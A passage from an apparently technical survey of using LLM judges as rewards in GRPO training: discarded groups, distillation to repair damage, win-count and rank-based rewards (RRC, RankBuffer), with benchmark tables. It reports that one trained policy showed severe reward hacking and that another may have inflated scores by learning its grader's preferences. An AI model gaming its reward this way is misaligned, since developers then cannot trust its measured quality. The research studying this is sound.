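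Mixing in tasks with checkable answers seems an obvious safeguard. The developers tried using the judge for 70% of prompts and answer checks for the other 30%, with 16 attempts at each prompt. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all 16 attempts get the same reward with probability

$$z(p) = p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}.$$

A group whose answers all get the same reward gives GRPO no training signal, so the training program discards it. This happens to 44% of groups for a problem the policy solves 95% of the time. The program discarded 35 to 49% of the answer-checked groups but none of the judged ones, because the judge's forced rankings always produced some difference in reward. The intended 70:30 split of judged to answer-checked groups therefore became roughly 80:20. Choosing problems that the policy solves about half the time would largely avoid discarded groups.

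The developers had more success with distillation. They used the policy from before judge training as a teacher and trained the damaged policy to match its word probabilities. This recovered 81% of the losses across six affected benchmarks and kept many of the gains. The training prompts contained no translation or extraction, so the recovery came from the teacher's general writing habits. Distillation also lowered some scores, including IFEval by 2.6 points and school mathematics in Indian languages by 4.8.

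Another experiment suggests that more training of the same kind would have increased the damage. When the developers pushed the model's parameters further in the direction that judge training had moved them, extractive question answering got worse by another 36% of the original loss.

### Rewards from rankings

Part of the difficulty is turning a pairwise judge's verdicts into the numerical rewards that GRPO needs. One common method compares each new answer with a fixed answer and uses as the reward the probability that the judge assigns to "A", the verdict that the new answer is better. After the judge writes out its reasoning, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so a slightly better answer and a much better one can get the same reward.

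Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a judge and an ordinary reward model on the same HelpSteer3 preferences. The judge was clearly better at ranking answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that advantage disappeared when they used its verdict probabilities as the reward. They then tried setting each answer's reward to its number of wins, either against the other answers in its group or against "anchor" answers from a fixed earlier policy.

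The table shows results for a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasons before answering.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Judge's verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

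The judge was the same size in every row that used one, so how a developer uses its verdicts can matter as much as modest differences in accuracy. Aggarwal and colleagues similarly found that, with their untrained judge and WildChat prompts, the policy scored 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2 when the judge compared answers in pairs and 40.1% when it scored each answer separately.

Comparisons are expensive, however. Comparing each of eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 judgments, more than comparing the answers with one another. Anchors therefore save work only if there are few of them or the group is large. *RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the cost by keeping an ordered list of earlier answers to each prompt. The judge places each new answer in the list with a single judgment, and compares new answers directly only if they land in the same gap. The position $q$ of an answer in a group of $G$, counted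 from 0 for the worst, becomes the reward

$$r = -1 + \frac{2q}{G-1}.$$

This method performed almost as well as counting wins within the group, while using less than half as many judge tokens. On all four benchmarks, it also beat five methods that score each answer separately. But because the rewards are equally spaced, neighbouring answers get rewards a full step apart even if they are equally good. The benchmark results also call for some caution, because the same Qwen3 model supplied the training rewards and graded every benchmark. Some of the policy's rise from 31.1% to 82.8% on AlpacaEval 2 may come from learning that model's particular preferences.

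Ranking answers doesn't remove the judge's mistakes either. Liu and colleagues tested a version of the win-count reward in which each answer earned its average win rate against the others in its group. Their non-reasoning pairwise judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of fixed pairs, but the policy trained with it still showed severe reward hacking.
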